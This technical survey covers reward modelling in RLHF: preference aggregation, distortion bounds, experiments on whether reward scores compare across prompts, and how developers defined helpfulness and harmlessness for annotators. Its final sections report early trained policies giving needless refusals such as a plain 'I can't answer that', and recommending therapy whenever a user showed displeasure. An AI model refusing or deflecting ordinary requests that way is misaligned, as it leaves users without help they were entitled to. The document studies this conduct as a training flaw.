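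They suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to reconsider its reasoning, resembles circuit 3 because it often wastes a little time but occasionally prevents a wrong answer. To test this, they paired two correct responses to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, preferred the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This supports only half of the explanation. Both responses were always correct, so the experiment left out the cases in which backtracking prevents a wrong answer. It also did not test whether backtracking would have fared better under numerical ratings.

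### Trade-offs between people

In these two theorems, comparisons fail even though everyone agrees. Disagreement adds another difficulty, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

When a developer pools comparisons from different people and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them, the scores provably rank responses by their Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

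Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which means that

average over Z of σ(r(A) − r(Z)) = average over Z of P(A preferred to Z),

where Z is a randomly drawn opponent. The right-hand side is A's Borda count. The left-hand side is an increasing function of A's score, and it is the same function for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. Their version allows some responses to be more common than others, as long as the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, and the Borda count then gives common opponents more weight.

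Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both others, but B has the highest average win rate and therefore the highest score. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts B about 0.3 above A. The reward model then predicts that 58% of annotators would prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A.

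The choice of pairs can change this order as well as the gaps. If the developer compares A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B both win 60% of their comparisons and receive the same score. If the developer compares A with B more often than that, A scores higher than B, and the difference is about 0.3 when they are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs.

This can happen without any deliberate choice of pairs. If a language model writes A and B equally often and writes C less than a fifth of the time, independently sampled pairs will favour A. If C is more common, they will favour B, even though every annotator prefers B to C. Paraphrases of C have a similar effect, because annotators prefer B to each of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer then has to decide how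 to measure similarity.

Real disagreements are large enough to cause such reversals. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts with the answers sampled at different frequencies. Sampling the answers unequally could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough. These were survey answers, not chatbot responses, so the percentages do not show how often reward models are affected.

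#### Whether the Borda winner is the best response

B may be a reasonable choice in the example, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, though critics object that it can also favour bland ones. Whether B has the higher average value depends on how strongly each group feels, which the rankings do not record.

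Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme, while high-income students would rather read something else. Suppose 80% of students have high incomes, and the information is worth −1 to each of them and +10 to each low-income student. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. If it were worth only +2 to each low-income student, the comparisons would be the same, but the average value would be −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different orders can produce the same comparisons.

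Some developers replace several annotators' labels with the majority choice before fitting the reward model, which can change the result again. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the three-response example, A would come first.

The Borda result also assumes that each response's score can vary freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if scores must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank response A above response B even when every annotator prefers B. This can happen because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may get the unanimous one wrong. Full reward models are not limited to fixed features, but their shared weights also link the scores of different responses.

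### Inferring strength from inconsistent choices

One reply to these proofs is that people choose less consistently when they care less. The main theorems above assume that annotators always choose the response they value more, so their choices don't show how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if one person follows the Bradley-Terry model and repeats each comparison many times, the fitted scores recover that person's values up to a constant.

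This could help with trade-offs between prompts if strength and consistency were related in the same way for all of them. In the medical example, a difference of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% preference, so the data could show that the medical correction matters far more than the stylistic changes. But the data could hardly show how much more, because most datasets have only a few labels for each pair. Annotators would choose against an improvement worth 10 about once in 22,000 comparisons and against one worth 100 about once in 10⁴³. Whitfill and Slocum also object that consistency can be a poor guide to importance, since annotators reject obvious but trivial errors almost every time.

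Zhao and colleagues add that a developer has to know the relation between strength and consistency in advance. Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability

v(A) / [v(A) + v(B)],

where v is the true value. This is also a Bradley-Terry model, with log v as the score. But multiplying the values of all responses to one prompt by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so the choices contain no information about how much that prompt matters. Under this model, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to m, the number of circuits.

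Pooling different people causes a further loss, even for a single prompt. Gölz and colleagues assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person prefers A to B with probability σ(k × [v(A) − v(B)]), where a larger k means more consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

If people choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.3.

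Suppose 1% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 99% value that response at 0 and the others at 0.0043. Each response in any pair is then chosen half the time. The minority almost always chooses its favourite, and the majority chooses against it slightly more than half the time. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.01, and each of the others has about 0.0043, but the favourite cannot be identified from the comparisons.

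A factor of 2.3 is a fairly mild worst case, and Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method trains a policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in direct comparisons, without first reducing preferences to scores. Conventional RLHF does worse. If the policy can move any distance from the starting model, the distortion is at most the square of that factor, or about 5.5 here. If that distance is limited, the worst case can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the developer can compare some pairs much more often than others.

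Later work makes the result for RLHF look less severe. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the starting model produces. If the two have the same distribution and the developer clips extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons between the starting model's own responses. However, Gölz and colleagues analyze each prompt separately and assume that the policy can respond to each one independently, so their guarantees do not address Whitfill and Slocum's objection about trade-offs between prompts.

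### Adding weights

Developers can also supply the missing information themselves, for example by giving medical prompts more weight than requests for limericks. This is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, which covers only algorithms that receive nothing but comparisons. In their example, a large enough weight on the medical prompt would produce the right choice.

One weight per topic is too crude, however, because two responses to a medical question may differ by a dangerous error or by a comma. Even one weight per prompt is enough only if we already know the relative sizes of the gaps between its responses. A ranking of three responses does not show whether the middle one is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Learning this requires cardinal feedback, which Whitfill and Slocum obtain by asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response.

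Where the developer applies the weight also matters. If the scores can vary freely, multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair by 500 does not change the score gap that minimises it. In a network with shared parameters, the multiplication makes the reward model fit that pair more closely at the expense of others, but the target gap is still the log-odds of the choice. To change the trade-off directly, the developer has to weight the reward during policy training. With GRPO, the developer has to apply the weight after dividing by the standard deviation, because the division would cancel a weight applied earlier.

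Developers may not need many numerical judgments. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that combines rankings with numerical judgments and keeps the distortion below a fixed constant. The number of judgments it uses is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of options. They also suggest that annotators could flag especially bad responses, or declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. Declaring ties works only where a coarse distinction, such as success or failure, captures most of what matters.

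### Modelling the spread of preferences

A reward model could also predict a range of values for each response, to show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts that an annotator will prefer A to B with probability

Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²]),

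where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large standard deviation moves the predicted probability towards 50%, so the model can use it to explain why people choose inconsistently.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in value for a model trained on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for one trained on both. The method detected the mixture without labels showing which half each pair belonged to.

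It cannot always identify disagreement, though. If annotators split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two strongly opposed camps. When the means are equal, the formula gives 50% for any standard deviations, so data on this pair alone cannot show which is true. Other pairs may help, but only if the assumptions about the shape of the distribution are right. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of standard estimators cannot reliably recover the variance of people's preferences from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

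Recording who made each choice removes much of this difficulty. Indifferent annotators who choose at random would repeat a choice only half the time, while members of opposed camps would nearly always repeat theirs. Shirali and colleagues show how to estimate the variance from pairs of labels by the same person.

A developer who has labels from every type of annotator can recover the average score gap. If the types choose independently according to the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are exp(sum of their score gaps). Training on unanimous choices therefore recovers the sum, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The method discards every comparison on which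 the types disagree, and it gives each type equal weight, which is a decision about whose preferences count.

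## Experiments on whether scores carry absolute quality

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, but a trained reward model still gives each response a definite score. Experiments can test whether these scores are comparable across prompts. One direct test is to pool responses to different prompts, select those with the highest scores, and check how good they are.

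### Selecting from a common pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) propose a protocol for this test in *Poolwise*. They start with a pool of responses to many prompts, where each response has a quality label from an outside source. The reward model scores the whole pool, and the result is the average label of the 30% of responses with the highest scores. They report within-prompt accuracy separately.

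The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses that NVIDIA released in 2023. The pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, and the selection keeps 454 of these 1,512 responses. One annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves gives 3.73. No reward model could be expected to reach 3.73, because a single rating is noisy and selecting by it favors responses that happened to be rated too high.

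The study focuses on six publicly released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three trained to predict ratings. The models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

This alone doesn't show that scores are comparable across prompts, since a model that could only rank the four responses to each prompt would also beat random selection. To isolate the comparison between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models each write six extra responses to every prompt. The reward model scored these twelve reference responses, and they subtracted the mean of those scores from the scores of the four candidates. This shifts all four scores for a prompt by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If scores differed between prompts only because of arbitrary offsets, subtracting the reference mean should have improved the selection,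 but all six models did worse.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating with raw scores | Change after subtraction | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | preferences | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | preferences | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | preferences | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
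| DPA | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

The 95% confidence interval for each loss excludes zero, and every model also lost quality when the researchers kept from 10% to 70% of the pool. The rating-trained models selected slightly better responses, but the comparison between the two groups is not fair because ArmoRM and DPA had HelpSteer ratings in their training data.

For the first Skywork model, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65 and the ones they replaced had an average of 3.31, which accounts for the loss of 0.33 (0.5 × (3.31 − 2.65)). Across the six models, the subtraction removed 29 to 102 responses from the third of prompts whose candidates were rated highest and added 28 to 91 from the third whose candidates were rated lowest.

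A likely reason is that some prompts are easier than others. When two small language models answer a prompt well, the candidates tend to be good too. Subtracting the reference mean removes this information along with any arbitrary offset. The result therefore shows that the useful part of the differences between prompts outweighs the arbitrary part, though the arbitrary part could still be large.

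Noise in the reference means explains little of the loss, because sampling error made up only 2% to 4% of their variance. Gentler corrections brought no clear improvement either. When the researchers used half of the prompts to choose what fraction of the mean to subtract on the other half, the best fraction was almost always zero. A regression that weighted the reference mean separately from a response's distance above it changed the quality of the selected responses by −0.011 to +0.018.

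The finding mostly held on other datasets. On RoSE, a set of news summaries labelled by how many of the reference facts they contain, five of the six models selected worse summaries after the subtraction, though the loss was clear for only four. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for every model. Comparisons between prompts matter a lot on IFEval because, for half of the prompts, the six candidates either all passed or all failed. The helpfulness of the HelpSteer responses selected by two language models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also fell after the subtraction, by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

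### Signs of poor calibration

Useful scores can still be badly calibrated. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, this share was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six reward models and −0.01, effectively zero, for human ratings of the same responses. The models scored responses to some prompts much higher than responses to others, while annotators on average did not.

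The human figure may partly reflect how NVIDIA collected the ratings. HelpSteer2 annotators saw both responses to a prompt before rating them, and the two helpfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.08 in the training data. Annotators may have marked one response down because the other was better, which would make the ratings partly relative too. In HelpSteer, where annotators rated responses independently, prompts accounted for 0.26 of the variance in ratings. Correcting for the noise in single ratings gives estimates between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the annotators. The reward models' shares on HelpSteer were 0.45 to 0.65, so the discrepancy there is much smaller and might disappear.

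A high share is also not a fault in itself, because stretching the top of the scale can change the share without changing which responses a developer selects. Two other checks are more informative. In the first, the researchers replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." and scored the responses again. The scores still clustered by original prompt, but the clusters were no longer closely related to quality. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Much of the clustering can therefore come from features of the responses such as subject or style, rather than from how helpful they are. However, scoring a chemistry answer as a reply to "Please respond." is an unusual task for a reward model, so it may behave differently in normal use.

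Every released reward model tested on HelpSteer2 scored responses to the longer half of single-turn prompts lower on average than responses to the shorter half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the two halves did not clearly differ. The gap in scores looks like an arbitrary offset, and a developer filtering by score would discard too many answers to long prompts.

The share of responses that a threshold kept also varied between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. HelpSteer2 may simply contain more good responses, which weakens the evidence for miscalibration. Responses above the threshold had similar average ratings in both datasets: 3.19 to 3.39 in HelpSteer2 and 3.17 to 3.38 in the half of HelpSteer used to set the threshold. However, different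 annotators gave these ratings under different procedures, so they may not be fully comparable.

### Training with correct, shuffled and missing averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training on the average quality of each prompt's responses improves selection. For one prompt, let e be the error (score − rating) on each response, and ē the average error. The usual squared-error loss splits into two parts:

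mean of e² = mean of (e − ē)² + ē².

The first part depends only on the gaps between responses to the same prompt. The second is the squared difference between those responses' average score and average rating. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt 3 points too high, the first part is 0 and the second is 9.

The researchers trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. One version used the full loss, another used the same loss with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and the third omitted the second part of the loss. They trained each version five times, with matched starting weights and data order, and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

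| Model size and training | Average rating of selection | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, correct averages | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion, shuffled averages | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion, no averages | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion, correct averages | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion, shuffled averages | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion, no averages | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version trained without averages had the highest within-prompt accuracy but selected worse responses than the version trained on correct averages. The advantage of correct averages was about 0.1 points and appeared in all five matched runs at each size. A developer who chose between these two versions with a benchmark such as RewardBench would pick the wrong one for filtering data.

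Another set of runs used HelpSteer2 preference pairs and included a Bradley-Terry model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on correct averages selected HelpSteer responses with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley-Terry model. Their within-prompt accuracies were much closer, at 68.1% and 66.8%.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The researchers compared two ways of choosing among nine existing reward models. Choosing the one that had selected the best responses on other prompts gained only 0.04 points over choosing the one with the best within-prompt accuracy, and the gain disappeared when they excluded prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. They also fine-tuned language models on data filtered either by raw scores or by scores with the reference mean subtracted. The two filters chose quite different data, but neither resulting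 model was detectably better.

### Why the proof and the experiments are compatible

Preference-trained scores can be useful across prompts, even though comparisons provably cannot determine prompt offsets. The two Skywork models, which were trained on preference pairs, lost the most when the researchers subtracted the reference means.

The proof shows only that the loss does not require a common scale. A network can still learn one because it uses the same weights for every prompt, and the base model's existing knowledge may also help.

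The runs without averages provide the clearest evidence for this explanation. Their loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss, doesn't change when the same constant is added to all of a prompt's scores. But when the researchers retrained this version on HelpSteer2 pairs, its selection averaged 3.18 with raw scores and 3.02 after they subtracted the reference means. The raw scores therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, even though the loss had not required it. The experiment doesn't show how much of this information came from the base model and how much from generalising from the comparisons.

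The proof still limits what a developer can conclude from a benchmark. If a large random offset were added to a Skywork model's scores for each prompt, the model would keep its within-prompt accuracy, but selecting by score across prompts would amount to picking prompts at random, with an expected rating of 2.83. Comparability across prompts is a by-product of training, so a developer has to test for it on the kind of data the scores will filter.

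### Giving the score a zero

Several researchers have tried to make the level of a score meaningful by collecting another kind of label. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every response they see. With two responses, the probability of choosing A becomes

exp(r(A)) / [1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where the 1 stands for rejecting both. Scores of 2.0 and 0.9 imply that annotators reject both responses 9% of the time. Scores of −1.0 and −2.1 have the same gap but imply 67%. An offset now changes the predictions, so the data can determine it. A response with a score of zero is as likely to be chosen as rejected.

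This zero marks what annotators will accept for a particular prompt. They may accept a mediocre limerick but reject a medical answer with one wrong dose, so equal scores for two prompts need not mean equal quality. The zero is also biased if the training data doesn't keep rejections in their natural proportion. By Rho and Lee's formula for this bias, discarding half of the cases in which annotators rejected every response would raise all the learned scores by log 2, or about 0.69. Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer2 annotators a similar option but excluded those labels from training.

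Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A 270-million-parameter language model continued the reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced the annotators, labeling positive text as acceptable. With ordinary best-of-n sampling, the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, because a larger sample gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response. Their alternative draws 16 responses and stops if the best one scores above 0.599. Otherwise it draws 16 more and requires a score above 0.748. This reduced the false acceptances to 63, but it also reduced the share of acceptable responses that passed from 95.4% to 65.7%.

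The improvement came from the stricter thresholds, because the ordinary method already used the learned zero. Rho and Lee did not compare their reward model with a Bradley-Terry model with its own calibrated threshold. The simulated annotator also applied the same standard to every prompt, so the experiment left out the variation in standards that makes real rejections hard to interpret.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two thresholds instead of one. Their reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, as in distributional preference learning. Comparisons alone cannot fix either the level or the scale of these numbers. The researchers therefore add labels that record whether each response exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. The probability of exceeding a threshold τ is

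Φ([μ − τ] / s),

so two such probabilities give two equations for two unknowns. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. Then μ must be 1 and s must be 2.

In practice the labels come from another reward model or from a judge, usually a language model, that rates responses. The researchers place the thresholds at fixed quantiles of those scores. The new model therefore inherits its zero and unit from those scores, along with any prompt offsets they contain. The method improved PPO training and best-of-n selection on datasets where annotators disagree, but neither use depends on a correct zero.

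*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. Training on preference pairs raises the probability that the chosen response has the higher rating. Some pairs carry the labels "bad", "normal" or "good", which push the ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses as a test. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained without the labels, rated most of the good responses above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5. Adding the labels moved the ratings into the intended ranges. On RewardBench, the calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

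However, extremes picked by experts are an easy test, and most filtering decisions concern responses in between. An AI system labeled the general data, with simple manual corrections, and these labels had a mixed effect on benchmark accuracy.

WildReward, released by Peng and colleagues in 2026, learns from signs of user satisfaction in real conversations and is meant to give scores that are comparable across prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on HelpSteer, its selection had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models. Subtracting the reference means lowered this average by 0.165 points, so its scores carried information across prompts, but no more visibly than the scores of models trained on ordinary preferences. HelpSteer may put WildReward at a disadvantage because its ratings come from paid annotators, who can value different things than users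 do.

### Giving the score a unit

A score gap is easier to interpret if annotators say how much better one response is. In Wang and colleagues' data, these statements matched the separate ratings fairly well. When annotators strongly preferred one response overall, the helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases. When they slightly preferred one, the ratings differed by exactly 1 point in 58% of cases. However, the same annotators gave both kinds of feedback and may have tried to keep them consistent.

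The researchers tried two ways of using the strength m, which is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. One version of the loss subtracts it from the score gap,

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m),

so that stronger preferences call for larger gaps. The other multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which gives strong preferences more weight without calling for larger gaps. On RewardBench, subtraction gave the same accuracy as the ordinary loss, 91.5%, while multiplication gave 92.7%. RewardBench tests only the order of responses, so it cannot show whether subtraction made the gaps more meaningful.

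Knowing the strength of a preference also doesn't give the scores a zero point. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a Bradley-Terry model with a similar subtraction, setting m to the difference in ratings. Its selection had an average rating of 3.07, which was little better than the ordinary version's 3.04 and well below the 3.22 achieved by the model trained on correct averages.

Grades such as "slightly better" may also mean different things for different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five people made more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, and from an Anthropic dataset. If money is worth the same to an annotator on every prompt, these amounts give the common scale needed for trade-offs between prompts. But they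 measure only the difference between two responses, so they do not determine prompt offsets.

Annotators estimated that naming a price made each label take 6% to 10% longer, though nobody timed them. The payments were hypothetical, and some annotators instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's values by that annotator's standard deviation to put all annotators on a similar scale. In a small separate check, annotators agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Some of the data appear to have been damaged. In one of the paper's two example pairs, the rejected response is only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, and the annotator valued the alternative very highly.

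To test whether the payments contained information that the choices did not, the researchers trained one model on the payments and another with ordinary DPO on the choices alone. They compared each model's score gaps with payments it had not seen. The model trained on payments had 56% lower squared error.

Much of this advantage comes from the design of the test. The winning model was trained to minimise squared error on payments, the same measure the researchers used to judge success, while DPO received only the direction of each preference. DPO would also do badly on this measure if its gaps were perfectly proportional to the payments but twice as large. It would have been fairer to correlate the gaps with the payments, or to rescale the gaps before measuring the error. The result does show that the payments were not pure noise, since a model could not have learned to predict random numbers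 on new examples.

Another experiment by Whitfill and Slocum comes closer to testing what payments are meant to measure. They constructed pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model was better overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The annotators' overall judgments were not part of the training data, so this advantage is less circular. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results, which may exaggerate the difference.

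With full-sized training on the real payments, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often on new pairs, 51.6% for payments and 51.1% for choices. Weighting each pair by its payment raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%, as expected if the payments directed training towards larger improvements. When the researchers raised β, the strength of the drift penalty, from 0.1 to 0.25, both methods picked the preferred response only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

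## How helpfulness and harmlessness are written into instructions

Ratings, choices and payments are all answers to a question that a developer wrote. In practice, that question is the criterion behind a reward model's score, and developers have written very different questions for "helpful" and "harmless".

### From broad words to a choice between two responses

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned AI system as helpful, honest and harmless. The Anthropic researchers chose these words because they are easy to remember and seemed to cover most of what people want from an assistant. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for details it needs, and suggests another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest one gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its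 confidence or abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with consequential advice. The researchers added that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures, and that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for the definition.

The line between helpfulness and harmlessness is partly a matter of convenience. Askell and colleagues note that the two criteria become one if withholding a benefit counts as harm. They kept the criteria separate because active harm and a missed benefit are fairly easy to tell apart in practice. A needless refusal therefore counts as unhelpful but harmless.

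The labelling task included little of this detail. Users of the team's interface saw two responses and typically had to pick the more helpful and honest one, and the question did not mention harmlessness.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected helpfulness and harmlessness data in separate conversations. In the helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn. In the harmlessness (red-team) conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes the same kind of task, explains that the reward model learns to give the more harmful response the lower score.

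Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define helpfulness or harmlessness and mostly let crowdworkers interpret both terms. A page of advanced instructions for the helpfulness task still told workers to check specific facts, distrust web links and never reward a false statement. One example concerns the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An invented price of $317 is "a terrible response", while a rough estimate with a warning that the assistant has no live data is a good one. Simply stating that the assistant cannot search the internet is also good, but slightly less helpful. Under the same instructions, the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so the helpfulness criterion already included some harmlessness. A later message to selected workers suggested treating factual errors on important questions as harmful, which brought honesty into the harmlessness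 criterion too.

The red-team question also limited what the reward model could learn from the data. Each conversation continued from the response the worker had picked, so red-team conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully explore the model's weaknesses. But after the first turn, the pairs contained few good ways of handling a harmful request. The reward model could learn from them what to avoid, and a simple "I can't answer that" was enough to avoid it. The researchers would have preferred a response that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to dissuade the user, which they called "hostage negotiation". At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

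In early versions, Bai and colleagues asked workers to choose the less harmful response. Some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and they made mistakes. The researchers recommended that others ask workers to pick the best response instead.

The two criteria often conflicted in these data. Reward models trained only on helpfulness pairs did much worse than chance on harmlessness pairs, and vice versa. A model trained on both has to infer from the text whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

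### Which criterion comes first

Using separate conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness postpones the question of which takes priority when they conflict. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT judged both in the same task, so they needed an order of priority. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, put helpfulness to the user before truthfulness and harmlessness when annotators ranked responses for training. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

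The researchers did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not settled which ones. Which requests a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent ones. The reward model therefore learned from a criterion that its developers did not regard as final. A response that followed a harmful instruction well could deserve a high score under the training instructions and a low one in the evaluation.

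The instructions for the final evaluations give much fuller definitions than Anthropic's. A helpful output follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and writing clearly without rambling. A truthful output is accurate and corrects false premises, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should say that she didn't. A harmless output doesn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, doesn't damage property, the environment or important institutions, and doesn't give bad real-world advice.

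The instructions also explain how to trade these off. Annotators should usually rank the more truthful and harmless output higher. They should prefer the more helpful one only if it meets three conditions:

- it is much more helpful
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task is not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.

If two outputs are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

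These rules still leave a lot to judgment, because nobody can say exactly where "slightly less truthful" ends. Early in the project, annotators marked whether an output was potentially harmful, but the team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. For example, toxic text is harmful in a chatbot but useful for training a system that detects toxic text. The researchers instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contains violent content, denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions are easier to answer but cover less of what people mean by harm.

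### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

Meta used separate guidelines, data and reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) defines helpfulness as how well a response fulfils the user's request and provides the requested information, and safety as whether the response is unsafe. Detailed instructions for making a bomb can therefore be helpful but unsafe. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure.

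For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses. The guidelines listed three areas of risk: crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Under the guidelines, a good response should first deal with any immediate danger, then explain the risks, then give further information if possible. This is close to the "hostage negotiation" behaviour that Bai and colleagues wanted to teach their model but could not.

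Annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were safe and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer safer responses. This makes safety an absolute priority in the safety data, which excludes any case where an annotator preferred a slightly risky but useful answer to an empty refusal.

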